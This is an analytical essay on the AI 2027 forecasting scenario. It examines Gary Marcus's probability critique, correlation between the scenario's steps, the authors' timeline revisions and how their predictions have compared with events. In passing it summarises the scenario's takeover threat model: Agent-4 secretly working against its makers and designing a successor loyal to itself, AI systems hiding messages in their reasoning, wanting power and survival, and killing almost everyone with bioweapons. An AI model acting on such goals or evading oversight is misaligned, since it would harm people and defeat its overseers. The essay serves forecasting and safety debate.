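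The scenario then splits into two endings (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues 2025). In the "race" ending, the committee decides to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust. American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a joint successor that is loyal to neither country. In mid-2030 this AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and by 2035 bioengineered human-like creatures sit in office-like rooms, approving of its work. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, and researchers build safer systems whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, but *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, predicts that power would then belong to a few dozen technology executives and officials at most.

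The project published research appendices alongside the story. They cover the arrival of the superhuman coder, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might have, computing power, and security.

### Marcus's objections

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus shares some of the authors' aims. He thinks the United States has done almost nothing about the risks of AI and that people need shaking up. But he complains that readers take the story for science when it is fiction. He also argues that frightening stories about imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money and encourage hawks in the United States and China, which speeds up the race the authors want to slow down.

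AI 2027 reminds Marcus of the Linda experiment. He says people love vivid scenarios and are not good at estimating probabilities from them. This gives readers a reason to distrust their sense that the scenario is likely, but not an estimate of its probability.

With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, Marcus then identifies techniques that he thinks the scenario uses in place of evidence. He says that interactive graphs and citations make a thriller look like research, and that the language shifts from neutral to emotional. When the technical account lacks detail, the scene moves to Washington. For instance, readers learn that the President has seen Agent-3 in a briefing, but not how it works.

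Marcus also argues that "AI 2027" never explains how anyone would build these systems. In the scenario, Agent-2 improves by training on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. He accepts that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody can check a generated answer about how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy, so he doubts that the method will work for most subjects.

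Marcus is less fair about Agent-3, which depends on "neuralese recurrence", a phrase he compares to the made-up science in *Star Trek*. The AI Futures Project does explain the term. Today's models reason at length by writing words and then reading them back. With neuralese, a model would feed its internal lists of numbers straight back into itself, which could carry more than 1,000 times as much information. The project cites a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta that tried this. As far as it knows, no leading company uses the method in its most advanced models, and it guesses that the method will become worthwhile by April 2027.

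Two of Marcus's objections to the forecasting are that AI 2027 describes a single future without estimating how likely any other is, and that it ignores the history of broken promises about AI. Optimists in 2012 expected driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 they expected chatbots to stop making things up within months. Marcus says very few major advances take only six months from conception to full use. AI 2027 allows about that long between the unreliable agents of mid-2025 and an Agent-1 that is great at AI research.

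Every later event depends on Agent-1 arriving on time, so Marcus argues that the errors accumulate. He calls the story "a house of improbable longshots" and says that a serious analysis would have given each one a probability. He then supplies some numbers himself. He supposes, "generously, perhaps to the point of being ridiculous", that each longshot has a 1 in 20 chance. He assumes that there are eight of them, that they are statistically independent, and that the scenario unfolds as described only if all eight happen:

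0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000000000039

That is about 1 in 25.6 billion. Marcus concludes that the chance of AI replacing us all with domesticated human-like animals in the next decade is "indistinguishable from zero", and that an asteroid is far more likely to hit him.

### What the number is a probability of

Marcus multiplied correctly, so any error must be in his inputs or in the event he assigns the result to. He mentions reliable agents, neuralese, particular political choices, the motives of future AI systems and the chance that people would give up without a fight, and in a footnote he questions whether manufacturers could easily turn car factories into robot factories. But he never lists the eight conditions, so nobody can check whether 5% is a reasonable probability for each or whether the scenario requires all of them.

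Marcus says he assumes independence "for simplicity". The 5% and the number eight are also illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the 5%. The table keeps his eight independent steps and changes only the chance of each.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 25.6 billion |
| 20% | 1 in 390,625 |
| 50% | 1 in 256 |
| 70% | 1 in 17 |
| 90% | 1 in 2.3 |

Even if each step had a 50% chance, the exact story would have less than a 0.5% chance, so it is improbable without Marcus's figure of 5% per step. The 5% matters for his stronger claim that the chance is "indistinguishable from zero".

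The event Marcus describes is narrower than the danger AI 2027 warns about. In his event, human-like animals in "glorified cages" have replaced everyone within ten years, after a "bloodless coup". The race ending has no bloodless coup, since the AI gradually takes control of governments and then kills almost everyone. Removing the creatures would not make that ending much better. But if an AI wiped out humanity in 2034 and bred no such creatures, Marcus's event would not have happened.

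Marcus does not give a tiny probability to either of two broader events. One is "AI takes over the world by 2035", which includes every way it could happen, with or without stolen weights, neuralese or human-like creatures. The other is "Someone builds artificial general intelligence by 2035", which also includes the futures in which people stay in control. He highly doubts that general intelligence will arrive within three years, but says he can't promise it won't happen in ten. He also restricts his comments to the darker ending. The slowdown ending shares the story up to October 2027, so the shared part must be at least as likely as the two endings combined.

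Marcus therefore doesn't claim that advanced AI has a 4 in 100 billion chance of arriving by 2035. But the asteroid comparison is the most memorable part of his essay, and he gives no figure for an AI takeover by any other route, so a reader could easily apply the number to the danger as a whole.

### Steps that come late and steps that never come

Marcus gives two different accounts of what happens if a step is missed. If great research agents do not arrive by the end of 2025, he writes, everything after that "gets moved back". A few sentences later he writes that if any single step fails to happen, "the entire scenario falls apart". Only some of the steps he doubts could stop the scenario altogether if they failed to happen.

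| Step that Marcus doubts | What would happen without it |
|---|---|
| Agents that are great at AI research by the end of 2025 | Later events would move back |
| Neuralese recurrence in 2027 | AI systems might reason in some other form that people can't follow, and the story would go on; if they reasoned in honest English, people would spot bad behaviour more easily |
| Quick conversion of car factories to robot production | The AI would depend on human workers for longer |
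| AI systems with goals that conflict with people's | The race ending would not happen, but superintelligence could still arrive |
| A political decision to keep racing | Events might go more like the slowdown ending |

The second row follows the AI Futures Project's own account. The project names two possible substitutes for neuralese: companies might train models to think in an efficient artificial language, or train them to make their written reasoning look good, which could teach them to hide messages in it. The project also allows that the first AI systems to automate research might still reason in mostly honest English, and says that its story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic". Neuralese is therefore not strictly necessary to the plot, but the dark ending would be less likely without it.

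If a step can fail only by being late, the 5% is at best the probability that it happens on time. Multiplying such figures gives the probability that the whole story happens on schedule, but we learn little from it about whether the same events will happen later. Suppose everything takes twice as long as AI 2027 describes. The scenario puts superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication, so it would arrive in August 2030. Every date would be wrong and the story as written would have failed, but readers would have had only 32 more months to prepare.

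Marcus expects a much longer delay, of years if not decades, which he considers good news because it leaves more time. That is a reasonable argument about timing, and he doesn't need the multiplication to make it. The AI 2027 authors think the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. The delay has been small so far. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which re-evaluates AI 2027's predictions, estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

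Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, makes the point about delay more bluntly in The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026). He considers the scenario an unlikely, science-fiction worst case, but finds its basic elements individually plausible. He thinks the timeline, which other experts have criticised most, is a small matter. "OK – add 20 years to the scenario," he writes. "Does that make you feel much better?" Like Marcus, he thinks extra time would help because people could use it to look for safeguards.

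Novella's argument has the opposite weakness to Marcus's. Eight steps can each be plausible even when all eight are very unlikely to happen together, so a reader can't judge the whole story by whether each part sounds reasonable.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Events are independent, like rolls of a die, if the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the next. The steps in AI 2027 are not independent, because each AI system speeds up the development of its successor. If OpenBrain had already built Agent-3, with 200,000 copies writing code faster than any human, Agent-4 would be much more likely than it looks today.

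Marcus himself gives a reason why the steps should fail together. He expects AI agents to make the same mistakes as large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because companies build agents on top of these models. That one weakness would cause Agent-1, Agent-2 and Agent-3 all to fail, but if he is wrong about it, several steps become more likely.

Lifland made a similar assumption in the appendix on timing. With Nikola Jurkovic and forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, he listed the abilities that a system with top marks on one test of AI research would still need to become a superhuman coder, such as handling very large codebases and working without feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, then simulated how long each ability would take to achieve. They assumed these times were positively correlated because they thought that if one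 ability proved hard, the others probably would too.

An invented example shows how much correlation can matter. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that we live in a fast world, where AI research goes well and each of eight steps has a 90% chance. Otherwise we live in a slow world, where each step has a 10% chance. Within each world, the steps are independent. The overall chance of any one step is

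0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%

A forecaster who treated the steps as independent would multiply 34% by itself eight times and get 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. The correct method is to work out the chance of all eight in each world and then combine them. In the fast world it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. In the slow world it is 0.1⁸, or 1 in 100 million. So the true probability is

0.3 × 43% + 0.7 × 0.000001% = 12.9%

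This is more than 700 times the first answer. The table shows how the gap opens up.

| Step | Chance given all earlier steps | Chance of reaching this point | Chance if the steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 74% | 25% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 88% | 21.9% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 90% | 19.7% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 90% | 12.9% | 0.018% |

The first success raises the forecaster's probability of being in the fast world from 30% to 79%, and the second raises it to 97%. Each further step then has close to a 90% chance, and most of the uncertainty is about the first two steps.

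The same can happen with Marcus's 5%. Say there is a 5% chance of a fast world where each step has a 90% chance, and that otherwise each step has about a 0.5% chance. Each step then has about a 5% chance overall, as Marcus supposed, but the chance of all eight is 2.2%, or about 1 in 46. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 5%. His figures for the single steps are compatible with any answer from zero to 5%, and he gets 4 in 100 billion by assuming the steps are independent.

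A forecaster who feels sure that the steps are independent should still allow for being wrong. Suppose Marcus were 99.9% confident in his calculation and assigned the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that each step had a 50% chance. That doubt would add about 4 in a million to his estimate, making it 100,000 times larger.

Marcus could reply that he meant each 5% to be conditional on the earlier steps. The chain rule would then justify the multiplication without assuming independence, but he would have to defend 5% at every stage. In September 2027 of the story, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system that is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. It is hard to see why the chance of a still better system by about the end of the year would be only 5% in that situation. Marcus's doubts are mostly about whether anyone could reach that situation.

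Correlation between steps can also make the scenario less likely. In its October 2027, the leak about Agent-4 causes public outrage, and foreign governments demand a pause. Faster progress might well alarm people sooner and lead governments to intervene, so technical success could make the later political steps less likely. Marcus's doubt that people would "go down without a fight" is an objection of this kind. The invented example leaves out this effect, because all eight of its steps go well in the fast world.

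The size of the effect also depends on how different the two worlds are. If each step has a 50% chance in the fast world and about 27% in the slow one, the overall chance of a step is still 34%. The chance of all eight is then 0.12%, which is about seven times the figure for independent steps instead of 700 times. The example shows that Marcus's product could be far too low, but it does not show that AI 2027 has a 13% chance. Nobody has estimated the real correlations between its steps.

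### What remains of the critique

Even without the figure of 4 in 100 billion, Marcus has a good argument that the exact story is very improbable. The authors don't disagree. *AI 2027* presents its story as "one of many possible futures" and says that much of it is guesswork. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through the details and offering specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. The team aimed for the most plausible story it could write at that level of detail.

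Marcus is also largely right about the appendix on timing, which he calls thoughtful. He says it shows at most that a superhuman coder could arrive in 2027, and that the coder is only one of many things the story needs. FutureSearch (2025) likewise called the superhuman coder "the first key piece in the story". These were the forecasts at publication, after the forecasters had allowed for factors outside their models.

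| Forecaster | Year by which a superhuman coder is 50% likely | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Marcus says that only one of the three was even 50% confident of a superhuman coder by 2027. He was describing the graph at the top of the appendix, which shows the results of one model. Jurkovic was that confident in the model, but none of the three was after the adjustments. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* later gave FutureSearch's median more precisely, as November 2033. All three still thought 2027 was possible, and the authors had chosen it as the single most likely year.

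The other appendices add more to the argument than Marcus acknowledges. The one on the speed of progress estimates how long each later stage would take if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, which is the kind of conditional estimate the chain rule needs. But it assumes that arrival, which the first appendix leaves in doubt, so a reader has to combine the two.

Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, makes a related complaint. The reviewer, who also expects fast progress, points out that the story's concreteness hides its authors' uncertainty. Lifland's 80% interval for one ability ran from two weeks to 18 months, and his interval for making the system cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years, but the story has to choose one date for each. The reviewer thinks a superhuman coder could come at any time from 2027 to 2035, and calls the story "a backwards rationalisation for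 how a singularity could happen". (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself too fast for people to follow.) The AI Futures Project says its authors were not trying to reach any particular ending. However, writing the story forward doesn't rule out rationalisation, since people who already expect an intelligence explosion may find each step towards one natural.

The reviewer also disputes the step in which about 200,000 superhuman coders make OpenBrain's research several times faster. The reviewer argues that AI companies already have more ideas than computing power to test them, and calculates that each coder would have only 25 advanced chips for its experiments. On this view, the coders would speed up research by a factor of between 1.2 and 3, while AI 2027 assumes about 5. This objection does not depend on how many steps the story has or whether they are independent.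 If it is right, progress after March 2027 would be slower even if everything before then went as described.

Marcus's charge that the authors describe no other scenarios is partly unfair. They wrote two endings, suggested substitutes for neuralese, said they had explored many other branches, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But the two endings split only in October 2027, so both include a superhuman coder in March 2027, the theft of Agent-2 and a race with China. Neither ending has the coder arriving in 2033, which was FutureSearch's median, or Agent-4 turning out to have the goals its makers intended. An appendix gives a range of dates for the first milestone, but the authors gave no probability for either ending or for futures that neither covers.

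## What the AI 2027 authors say their story represents

Marcus complained that AI 2027 describes one future without estimating the chance of any other. Its authors have commented on how likely they thought their story was, but in different terms in different places. They have called it a best guess, a story set in the modal year, a fast case at about the 80th percentile, and the most plausible story they could write in that much detail. Some of these descriptions are about the year, some are about the speed of progress, and some are about the plot.

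### Best guess, mode and 80th percentile

On the scenario's website, the AI Futures Project calls the story "our best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade. The team says it aimed for predictive accuracy and was not making recommendations. It also calls the task impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war that breaks out in 2027. Its forecast through the end of 2026 extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, in the story, AI systems speed up AI research so much that the trends become far harder to predict.

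On its site, the AI 2027 team calls the pace of 2027 "roughly our median guess". Within that year of the scenario, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at every task.

In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no". While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, though his modal year was still 2027. The rest of the team, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s and also expected automation to go more slowly. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that about 80% of the futures they had in mind would go more slowly. The percentile refers only to speed, so the other 20% or so includes futures in which nobody steals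 any weights and no committee votes on Agent-4.

The story stayed set in 2027 partly for practical reasons. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022, and it was still 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. Modelling by Lifland and Jurkovic helped to push his median to 2028 by February 2025, when the draft was nearly finished. Kokotajlo has said that the team considered moving the story back by about a year but decided that this would take a lot of time and change none of its implications. He said they would have rewritten it if the modelling had made 2027 look implausible. He explained the change in the site's first footnote and did not expect people to make so much of it.

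Lifland gave the fullest account in August 2026. He told AXRP that everyone on the team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the single most likely one. On the questions they thought most important, including whether AI systems would turn against people and how involved governments would get, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in many details that they knew were individually unlikely.

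Lifland's example was Agent-4's goals. The team guessed that AI systems would come to want, for their own sake, things useful for almost any purpose, such as power and survival. Lifland recalled giving this guess a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%", and said any specific answer would have been unlikely because nobody can predict an AI's exact goals. He also admitted that the team had never worked out exactly what it was trying to maximise.

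| Part of the story | What the authors have claimed for it |
|---|---|
| Events to the end of 2026 | An extension of existing trends |
| 2027 as the year of the intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's modal year, and close to it for the others |
| About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | "Roughly our median guess", though Alexander wrote that he and others expected slower automation |
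| AI systems that turn against people, and heavy government involvement | What the team thought most likely |
| The particular goals of the AI systems | Perhaps 10–20%, as Lifland recalls |

The phrase "best guess" fits some rows of this table much better than others. Multiplying the rows would not give the story's probability, because only the last row is a probability.

### The likeliest path is not a typical one

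The probability of a modal year is the total probability of every future in which the event happens that year. A modal story is the single most probable path through all the events an author chooses to describe. Lifland explained to AXRP why the team had tried not to write the story only by asking, month after month, what was most likely to happen next. If there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event, an author who always writes the most likely month never includes one, and the story's world ends up too calm.

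AI 2027 covers 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027. If the chance of a shock is 3% in each of them, and the months are independent, the chance of no shock at all is

0.97³³ = 36.6%

so there is a 63.4% chance of at least one. The table shows how the likeliest path can still be the one without any.

| Shocks in 33 months | Total chance | Number of different paths | Chance of each path |
|---|---|---|---|
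| None | 36.6% | 1 | 36.6% |
| One | 37.4% | 33 | 1.1% |
| Two | 18.5% | 528 | 0.035% |
| Three or more | 7.6% | More than 8 billion | 0.001% or less |

The calm path is more than 30 times as likely as any other single path. But exactly one shock is slightly more likely than none, because the shock could come in any of 33 months.

The most likely path may also end in a different year from the modal year. Suppose the calm path leads to superintelligence in December 2027 and any shock delays it until 2028. The most likely path then ends in 2027, but the modal year is 2028, with a 63% chance. Telling a calm story and setting it in the modal year are therefore separate choices, and a reader can accept one and doubt the other.

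Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more extraordinary events, but they would have had to choose which event happens and when. If there are ten equally likely kinds of shock, a path with one particular kind in one particular month has a probability of about 0.11%, and the calm path is more than 300 times as likely. Adding the shock makes the story more like the futures we should expect but much less probable. Lifland said it also gives critics something to attack, since that exact event probably won't happen.

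An AI safety researcher who largely shares the team's expectations made the same complaint soon after publication, calling the story unrealistically smooth. He wrote that in the real world a president may put huge tariffs on chips, terrorists may strike, or a large country may invade its neighbour. He compared the team's method to planning a building project by imagining the most plausible next step each time, which usually produces a schedule that is too short. He also thought that surprises could slow AI progress down by more than they could speed it up. If so, a story without surprises will tend to move faster than its author's median forecast, and he predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 as too fast.

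The story's dramatic events, such as the theft of Agent-2 and the leak to the *New York Times*, result from the race between the companies and countries in the plot. The story leaves out events whose causes have nothing to do with AI.

### Why there are two endings

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first. It says it added the slowdown branch afterwards because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. For the second ending, unlike the first, the team chose the kind of outcome it wanted and then looked for a believable way to get there.

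AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why a forecast should have two endings, given that the team seemed to think the race ending more likely. Lifland did not dispute the premise. He said the team wanted to show what success would look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. They also wanted to reach a wider range of readers, and worried that a single ending would make the team seem more confident than it was.

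In the published slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses a lead of a few months to make its AI systems safer, and the new methods happen to work. The team also tried for a while to write a version in which people would still be safe if a few months were not enough. No version seemed realistic, because the team could not make the politics between the United States and China believable over a longer delay. Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier than it should in the good ending. The researcher who found the story too smooth went further, describing the slowdown ending as an exercise in hope, full of very optimistic assumptions. Lifland maintained that both endings were plausible.

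The second ending shows uncertainty only about what happens after people discover that Agent-4 is working against them. It does not show the authors' doubts about the year, because both branches have the same dates until October 2027. It can also lead readers to think the two outcomes are equally likely, which at least some of the authors did not believe.

### Objections to choosing 2027

A computational physicist who examined the scenario's timing model objected that the story matched no author's median forecast. He suspected it spread widely because it combined a gripping short story with research that looked rigorous. He had many complaints about the model, but his point about the medians is correct, and the authors had said the same at publication, in the footnote and in Alexander's post. Readers who knew only the title would have learned the year but not how uncertain it was.

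In an online discussion about communicating uncertain forecasts, another critic found it slightly misleading to pick the most likely year. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so the critic thought the natural choice was 2029 or 2030. He also worried that once 2027 passed without a catastrophe, many people would decide that the forecasters are always wrong and ignore the rest of what they say.

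One co-author replied that a modal year is a fair choice if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. A modal year with a 15% chance of arrival by its end would only just pass. He said the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view because the team preferred to give one person the final say rather than design a story by committee. He conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' views.

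Another participant defended the earlier date by comparing it to planning a project. Someone may expect a project to take six months, but the steps in their written plan may add up to only four, because the other two months are for problems nobody can name in advance. By this reasoning, a story set in 2030 would have had to include three years of specific setbacks, each unlikely. The critic answered that "as expected" ought to include the usual delays. That is fair if the purpose is to tell people when to expect something, but a step-by-step plan is easier for a colleague to check, and the AI 2027 team wanted people to say which steps they disagreed with.

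The critic also thought it prudent for leading forecasters to lean towards later dates in public. A participant replied that it could equally be called prudent to warn people about a serious danger that may arrive sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. Readers can't learn that chance from either argument, and "our most likely year" could mean 10% or 40%. The appendix on timing did show how the forecasters spread their probability over arrival dates for the superhuman coder, but a probability next to the date in the story itself would have answered much of this criticism.

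### Reports of a postponed doomsday

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The same month, Marcus published *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, in which he wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that artificial general intelligence would probably not arrive this decade. With a median of about 2030, that was just about true. But Marcus also concluded that it was not coming during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, "and never was". A median of 2030 doesn't support that, because it is compatible with a substantial chance of an earlier arrival. Marcus added that Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, was angry about having believed in the earlier date.

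On 22 November the AI Futures Project added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". The team wrote that it did not know when anyone would build artificial general intelligence, that 2027 had been its modal year at publication, and that its medians had been somewhat later.

The misunderstandings continued after the project released a new forecasting model at the end of December. In the first days of January 2026, newspapers in several countries reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of the world. The Hungarian site Qubit, in *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), said the apocalypse was off for now, or at least delayed. It joked that this was bad news for people waiting for the end of the world, because the new forecast gave no date for humanity's destruction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge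 lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article, reported that the forecast for AI that programs by itself had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that the forecast for superintelligence was now 2034.

The project answered later that month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists three mistakes in the coverage. The first is that several articles implied the team had been confident about 2027. This seems a little unfair to the *Guardian*, because Antena 3's summary does say that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that other team members had later dates.

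The second mistake was to compare the old modal year with the date that the new model produces when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the model's median date. For example, if each of ten independent delays has a 20% chance of adding a year, the median length of each delay is zero, so a calculation that uses only medians predicts no delay. But the chance that at least one delay happens is 89%, and the median total is two years. In a more complicated model, the error can go the other way. The project called the reporters' comparison wrong but admitted that the mistake was easy to make, because the project had not shown its new modes or old medians prominently.

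The third mistake was attributing the forecast to the wrong person. The model's website used Lifland's settings by default, and the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, which is presumably where the 2034 figure came from. The website did explain whose settings they were, but the project has since made Kokotajlo's the default.

The change is smaller when each man's forecasts for the same milestone are compared. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, or about three and a half. The *Guardian*'s figures, as Antena 3 reported them, would lead a reader to think that one man had moved his forecast by about seven years. Still, two and a half years is a large change in nine months, and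 the press was right that both men had become less worried about the near future.

### The medians since publication

Both forecasters had previously spent years moving their estimates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. The next table shows the changes after AI 2027 was published. The project did not always forecast the same milestone, so the dates in different rows are not always comparable.

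| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | December 2030 | January 2035 |
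| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | 2027 |

Here, artificial general intelligence means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder in the story. A superhuman AI researcher could take over every part of AI research.

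The first five rows come from the project's January correction. Kokotajlo's April 2026 dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which also reports that Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. Lifland's April dates come from a less reliable source, AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*.

In July 2025, Lifland moved his median to a later date because the team had corrected errors in its model and because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November he moved it later again because of the new model's early results. His forecast has differed from Kokotajlo's throughout, and part of the gap has no formal explanation. Lifland describes the largest remaining difference over automated coders, apart from the model's settings, as "a pure vibes-level difference". In a note for the AI Futures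 Project, he wrote that Kokotajlo feels coding agents' progress points to 2027 or perhaps 2028, while he himself feels it will take longer.

In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates slightly earlier and changed what they meant. The team admitted it had never been clear about whether it was forecasting when a milestone would actually arrive or when it would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed development. Its documents had implied the first, but some forecasters had assumed the second. All forecasts from then on would assume that development went as fast as was technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would delay the milestone without showing that the forecast was wrong. The new medians should also be somewhat earlier than when the team actually expects the milestones, if its members think a slowdown is at all likely.

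Lifland wrote in the same update that he was glad he had overruled the original model in April 2025. The model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he had chosen 2030, and in August he thought his date looked better. Three months later, he expected the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.

The reason was a report from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the AI Futures Project's response, which said that if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of AI 2027. The whole team now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027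 if nobody substantially slowed development, and its members put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," Kokotajlo wrote. He had earlier put the chance of progress speeding up this much at about 4%.

The blog puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and it warns that some people are overreacting to the report. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disagrees more strongly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts of this kind greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. METR also gives a wide range, saying it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

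The exact story in AI 2027 has almost certainly failed already. In it, China has begun to merge its leading AI research into one national effort by mid-2026, and in August the project wrote that it would probably have heard if this had happened. The authors were nonetheless giving roughly even odds at the time that AI would outperform top experts before 2028 if nobody slowed it down.

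## How AI 2027's predictions have compared with events

Marcus wrote that all of AI 2027 falls apart if one step fails to happen. By late 2026 several steps had not happened, so his claim can be checked against how the others turned out. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in February and August 2026, both times mainly measuring how fast events were moving compared with the scenario.

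### How the project measures pace

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, grades 15 numerical predictions and estimates a "pace of progress" for each. A pace of 100% means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means they are moving half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that figure in October. The rise took two or three months in the story and six or seven in reality, so the actual pace was between 30% and 50% of the scenario's. Lifland later gave the project's own figure as 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

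The overall result ranges from 58% to 84%, depending on how the 15 figures are combined. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less informative than what AI systems can do with it. They therefore averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, and settled on roughly 65%.

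The project then used the pace to move the story's dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. The table divides those months by different paces.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
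| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

In February the project expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly, so it moved the 65% dates back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The August update gave a range of 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. Part of the rise since February may come from changes to the list of predictions. The AI Futures Project dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of its clearest misses, and its computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out the computing budget of China's leading company because it lacked data.

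### A miss, a hit and a disputed grade

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for AI systems to fix, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score by then was 74.5%, and it had reached only 81% by the end of the year.

The AI 2027 team predicted that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. By comparison, respondents to a forecasting survey about 2025 underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. They also overestimated SWE-bench scores, predicting 88% for the end of the year. One respondent, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that their December 2024 forecasts were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*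 also found that forecasters had overshot on benchmarks. The AI 2027 team therefore made a common mistake about benchmarks and avoided a common mistake about revenue, but it published in April 2025 and had several more months of revenue figures.

The disputed grade is for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Uplift drives everything that happens in the story's 2027, and in February it was progressing at only 17% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts argued that this number mattered most, and that the 65% figure mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world.

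Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was harsh. When the team wrote AI 2027, it overestimated how much AI was already helping. METR then published a randomised trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the team lowered its estimate for early 2025. The team then estimated that AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as it had first thought AI was helping at the start of the year.

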